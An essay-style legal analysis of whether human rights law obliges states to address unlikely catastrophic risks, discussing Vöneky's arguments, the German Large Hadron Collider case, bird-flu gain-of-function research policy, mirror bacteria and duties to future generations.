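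Under the right to life, a state must not kill people arbitrarily and must protect them from others, including private companies. In the central step of her argument in *Regeln für Ungeregeltes*, Vöneky (2018) extends the duty to protect to dangers that will probably never materialise. The worse the possible harm, she reasons, the less likely it has to be before the state must act. Governments must therefore at least investigate unlikely risks of catastrophe, and then reduce them by proportionate means. They have wide discretion over how they do this, as long as the measures are not ineffective. She thinks this duty would also counteract people's irrational tendency to neglect small risks.

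On this account, states may not ignore the dangers of AI or genome editing just because no treaty covers them. If genome-edited insects escaped from a private laboratory that the government had negligently failed to regulate, the government could owe reparation. Vöneky acknowledges that lawyers have not settled how to keep such a duty from turning into strict liability, which states have not generally accepted.

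She also admits that extending human rights to mere risks is controversial. To support the extension, she cites drafts of a Human Rights Committee commentary on the right to life, which asked states to address general conditions that may eventually threaten lives, such as industrial accidents. The final version, adopted in 2018, kept that example. It is helpful but limited evidence, because industrial accidents happen every year and a government can learn from them which precautions work, while nobody can learn this from human extinction.

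Another difficulty is that human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own territory or under its control. The Human Rights Committee takes a broader view, but the United States, for example, has long rejected it. This limit would be serious if one state polluted a river that flows into another, but it is less serious for a pandemic, because a government that protects its own population from a worldwide disaster also protects everyone else.

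### The worry about cost-benefit reasoning

In *Existential Risks, the Precautionary Principle, and Human Rights*, Voeneky (2015) noted that scientists and philosophers had dominated the debate and hardly anyone had made legal arguments. She feared that utilitarian reasoning, which governments can easily turn into cost-benefit analysis, would become the main or only basis for new rules. She proposed considering a declaration modelled on UNESCO's 2005 bioethics declaration, which connects ethical principles to human rights. It could include utilitarian principles about risk, but only those compatible with human rights law.

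A government might calculate that secretly infecting a hundred prisoners with a new virus would speed up a vaccine and save ten thousand people. The principle of maximizing expected value could justify this plan. But human rights law forbids medical experiments on people without their free consent, so the principle fails the test no matter how many lives the plan would save.

Vöneky also objects that the numbers are often missing. Nobody can calculate the chance that terrorists will misuse a result, or the eventual value of basic research. She thinks human rights are a better basis for judging basic research, because freedom of research gives it a value that does not depend on predicting its benefits.

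This objection is weaker than she suggests. A court deciding whether a restriction is proportionate must also compare uncertain harms with uncertain benefits, and she accepts that the decision should include a risk-benefit assessment where feasible. The real difference is that some rights rule out certain trade-offs, and that a government that restricts research must give reasons to the people it restricts.

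Vöneky also offers four principles for a future declaration, which she considers compatible with human rights:

- People who promote research that seriously endangers human life should have to show that its advantages outweigh its disadvantages.
- States should ban research that carries a risk of catastrophe and has no chance of a concrete benefit.
- If a technology endangers humanity, its developers should share the benefits with humanity.
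- If both a great danger and a great benefit have unknown probabilities, a state may let its democratic process decide.

The principle about advantages is hard to reconcile with her argument. If nobody can quantify the benefits of basic research, its promoters may be unable to show that the benefits outweigh the dangers, and freedom of research would then give them very little protection. A weakness of the appeal to democracy is that a parliament can accept a risk for its own voters, but people abroad, who did not elect it, would face the same pandemic.

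### The collider case in Germany

Courts have rarely had to consider an alleged risk of extinction. One exception is a German woman's complaint to her country's Federal Constitutional Court about the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva. She feared that its experiments would create black holes that could swallow the Earth. According to BreakingNews.ie's *Large Hadron Collider unlikely to cause apocalypse, court rules*, she argued that Germany, as a member of CERN, had to intervene so that the experiments used only a "harmless amount" of energy.

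She relied on the state's duty to protect her life. Administrative courts had turned her down in 2008, and on 18 February 2010 the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010) declared her complaint inadmissible because she had not substantiated it. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports that the judges found she had offered no "coherent account" of how the disaster would happen. However great the alleged harm, she had to describe at least a conceivable link between it and the experiments, though she did not have to prove that the disaster would happen. The judges reasoned that people could otherwise block any research project by inventing a suitable warning.

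Vöneky reads the decision as support for a duty to assess risk. On her reading, the German government had to evaluate the danger beforehand, and in this case doing so was enough. The decision is weak support for an international rule, since the judges applied the German constitution and never reached the merits. But it does show that a court can respond calmly to a claim about human extinction and treat it as a legal matter.

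The quality of the risk assessment is more troubling. In a review for CERN, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) examined black holes and several other hypothetical dangers and found no risk. Their argument was strong, because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars. But all five worked in CERN's theory division. A higher administrative court in Münster later relied on CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008 when it also rejected the case, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

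*Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) examines the argument of the American lawyer Eric Johnson, who thinks courts must be prepared to stop such experiments if necessary. Judges cannot redo the physics, but they can check whether the assessors had a stake in the answer and whether anyone independent reviewed their work. If the German court had required an independent assessment, it would probably have reached the same result with better justification.

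### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The German judges' threshold excludes fears that lack a mechanism, but some biological research easily meets it. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had made bird flu viruses able to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. They wanted to know which mutations to watch for in nature. More than half of the people known to have caught the natural H5N1 virus had died. A version that spread easily between people and stayed as lethal could kill an estimated 20 million to 1.6 billion people.

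Officials call such work dual-use research of concern. *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use* quotes a definition that covers research whose results people could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. An accidental leak is another danger.

The Biological Weapons Convention does not settle whether scientists may do these experiments. It does not prohibit work for peaceful purposes, and the ferret studies had such a purpose. Vöneky points out that the convention does not guard against the misuse of peaceful research. It has no laboratory safety standards, no procedure for reviewing experiments and no rule on publishing results. These omissions leave a gap, which the duty of due diligence partly fills. The convention also gives its parties a right to the fullest possible exchange of materials and information for peaceful purposes, so a principle that cut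 poorer countries off from ordinary vaccine research would conflict with that right.

Human rights protect scientists as well as the people at risk. Vöneky derives freedom of research from the freedoms of thought and expression in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights goes further by recognising everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and obliging states to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". This right to science therefore belongs to both virologists and patients who need a vaccine. The UN committee that monitors the covenant said in 2020 that the right is compatible with precaution against unacceptable harm, including harm that is serious and effectively irreversible.

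The two most important countries for this research have each ratified only one of the two human rights covenants. The United States has ratified the one on civil and political rights, and China the one on economic, social and cultural rights. Both governments have accepted some obligation concerning life or health and some concerning research, but a lawyer would have to argue from different texts in each country.

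### A moratorium, prior review and a ban on publication

A moratorium stops a type of research until states or scientists know how to do it safely. From October 2014 to December 2017, the American government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. Withholding money is easier to justify than prohibiting research, because freedom of research does not usually entitle a scientist to a grant.

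A worldwide prohibition would need a much more precise definition. Virologists routinely alter viruses to make vaccines or to study a disease in mice, and the American government soon let some of the stopped projects resume. A ban on "making pathogens more dangerous" might fail the lawfulness requirement because researchers could not tell in advance what it covers. It might also be unnecessary for experiments that an independent committee could make safe. A temporary ban on a short list of experiments, such as making a highly lethal virus spread through the air between mammals, is much more likely to pass the test.

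Under prior review, an independent body must approve a dangerous experiment before it starts. In 2016 the Human Rights Committee told Namibia to ensure that people could do research without the state's permission. Requiring a licence for every experiment would clearly conflict with that view, even though prior review looks milder than a moratorium.

A narrow requirement is easier to defend. An article published by the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a German organisation that follows genetic technology critically, estimated that only about ten projects a year in Germany would count as dual-use research of concern, and concluded that submitting them to an independent commission would not burden researchers disproportionately. Germany's main research funder and its national academy of sciences preferred self-regulation and issued a code of conduct in 2014. uni'wissen (2015), a University of Freiburg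 magazine, reports the opposing argument that the state must regulate the most important matters affecting basic rights, so scientists cannot decide alone when to abandon an experiment. That argument is persuasive here because a voluntary code does not protect the public from a laboratory that ignores it.

Prior review also fits best with the rest of the law. States already have to assess risky activities that could harm their neighbours, and a review can consider the benefits of the particular experiment. Its weakness is that reviewers may approve too much, since scientists tend to review colleagues whose work resembles their own. *The Increasing Global Biosecurity Threat* (Blog of the APA, 2025) argues that these decisions need expertise from many disciplines because everyone has a stake in them. That would help, provided the reviewers can also refuse permission.

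A ban on publication restricts expression directly, and the bird flu studies illustrate how hard it is to justify. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended that the journals leave out key details of the methods. Critics replied that laboratories monitoring wild birds needed to know which mutations to look for, and nobody had a working system for sharing the details only with trustworthy researchers. The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised papers. The Dutch government had meanwhile insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his paper to the journal, as if he were exporting dangerous goods. It granted the licence, and both papers appeared in full.

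By the time anyone considers banning publication, the virus exists and several people know how to make it. Reviewing the experiment before it is done restricts speech less and protects the public better, so a general ban on publishing would usually fail the test of necessity. A rule that withheld only the instructions for making a virus that an amateur could copy might pass.

### Mirror-image bacteria

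The molecules of life, like gloves, come in left- and right-handed forms that mirror each other. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to build such cells, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should do so without compelling evidence of safety. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules and might fail to detect a reversed one. Viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it. It could then spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists thought making one was at least a decade away.

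The Biological Weapons Convention covers microbial agents whatever their origin, so a state may not make a mirror bacterium as a weapon. Peaceful attempts to make one fall into the same legal gap as the bird flu experiments. The Cartagena Protocol might apply if someone shipped the organism across a border, but the United States has not joined it.

A moratorium passes the test more easily for mirror bacteria than for research on viruses. The rule "Do not create a living mirror bacterium" is precise, and no laboratory would have to give up an organism it already has. Most of the expected benefits come from mirror-image molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs and which chemists can produce without living cells. The rule is also consistent with states' duty to protect life and with the right to science as the UN committee interprets it. Prior review seems too weak, because a reviewer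 who approved creating a living mirror cell would be relying on containment never to fail.

Vöneky's own principle would not clearly require this moratorium. It applies only if research has no chance of a concrete benefit, and mirror bacteria might one day make drugs cheaply. Gardiner's restricted version of precaution works better because it requires only that the extra benefit be small compared with what everyone would risk.

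The earlier steps are the difficult cases. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, which builds a cell's proteins, would help chemists make drugs but would also bring a complete mirror-image organism closer. Banning it now would block medical research to prevent an organism that could not be made without several further inventions. It would probably be proportionate to require prior review for such steps and to start the moratorium at the point where researchers try to assemble a mirror-image cell that can reproduce.

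### People who are not yet born

A common objection to Voeneky's account is that human rights protect living people, while much of what makes extinction terrible is the loss of everyone who would have lived later. She accepts that human rights do not protect future generations, but replies that states should still consider risks over about 70 years to protect people already alive. In 157 countries, a child born when she was writing could expect to live longer than that.

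This reply works for the dangers people fear most. An engineered pandemic would kill people who are alive now, and each person's right to life is just as strong when eight billion people are at risk. The reply works less well for slow disasters. If a mirror bacterium escaped and took two centuries to ruin the world's crops, nobody alive today would be among the people it harmed most.

Even the duty to future people is complicated. Voeneky and Neuman summarise a chapter by the bioethicist I. Glenn Cohen, who distinguishes children who will certainly exist from people whose existence depends on the decision being made. He finds it implausible that a right to health should exclude the first group, but thinks that including the second raises very complicated moral questions. Extinction raises these questions in an extreme form because it would prevent any future people from existing.

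International law addresses future generations more than it did when Voeneky wrote in 2018, most clearly in the climate opinions of 2025. A principle that protects people born after 2100 is therefore more coherent with the law than it was then. It remains consistent with human rights as long as it does not sacrifice living people's basic rights to secure a larger future population.

### When rights point both ways

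Human rights can also conflict, and an appeal to them can then support either side. A flu experiment, for example, may endanger people if the virus leaks but protect them if it leads to a vaccine. Vöneky answers that such cases can still be resolved by asking whether a measure reduces the risk effectively without restricting research disproportionately.

That question rules out extreme answers, such as banning all virology or leaving every laboratory alone. It does not settle whether a committee should approve a project that has a small chance of preventing a pandemic and an even smaller chance of starting one. Two honest committees could decide differently and both be consistent with human rights law. The APA's blog mentions the temptation to call mass death from such research "incomparable", which would make it impossible to weigh against any benefit. A committee that took this view could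 not justify permitting even a very safe experiment.

If the law cannot select the right answer in these cases, it has to rely partly on procedure. It can at least require that the decision-makers be independent, hear from those who would bear the risk and publish their reasons. An agreed limit on the probability of mass death would narrow the disagreement further.

### Coherence with unjust law

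One objection to testing a principle by its coherence with existing law is that the law itself may be bad. Peters gives the examples of colonial law and parts of Nazi law, which were orderly but patently unjust. She also quotes a study of the International Law Commission that calls coherence "a formal and abstract virtue", and other scholars who describe it as a shield against changes in values. In the 1970s, newly independent states tried to reform the world economy through international law. According to the legal scholar Sué González Hauck, lawyers used ideas such as system and coherence to dismiss these attempts as politics, and this preserved Western dominance.

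Testing an ethical principle for coherence with existing law carries a real danger when a technology could cause a catastrophe. The law has tolerated nuclear deterrence for decades, so a government could argue that a ban on imposing catastrophic risks on other countries does not cohere with it. A rule that allowed only the great powers to impose such risks might fit state practice well.

Voeneky's formulation partly avoids this result, because she wants principles to cohere with international law only so far as it reflects ethical values. She could say that the law's tolerance of deterrence reflects the balance of power and deserves no weight. But someone then has to decide which parts of the law are ethical before using the law to test ethics. This is circular but not hopeless, since people can revise a moral principle in light of the law and criticise the law in light of the principle.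 Still, a government that disagrees about deterrence will also disagree about the result of the test.

Peters still defends legal order, arguing that it is necessary for just law, though not sufficient, and that weaker states often benefit when courts can hold powerful ones to general principles. This supports keeping consistency as a strict requirement for filling gaps, even where the existing rule is bad. A state that wants to end nuclear deterrence or close a loophole for dangerous research can still say so and propose a treaty. Coherence should count for less, because a poor fit with the habits of powerful states is a weak reason to reject a principle that protects people from mass death and contradicts no binding rule.
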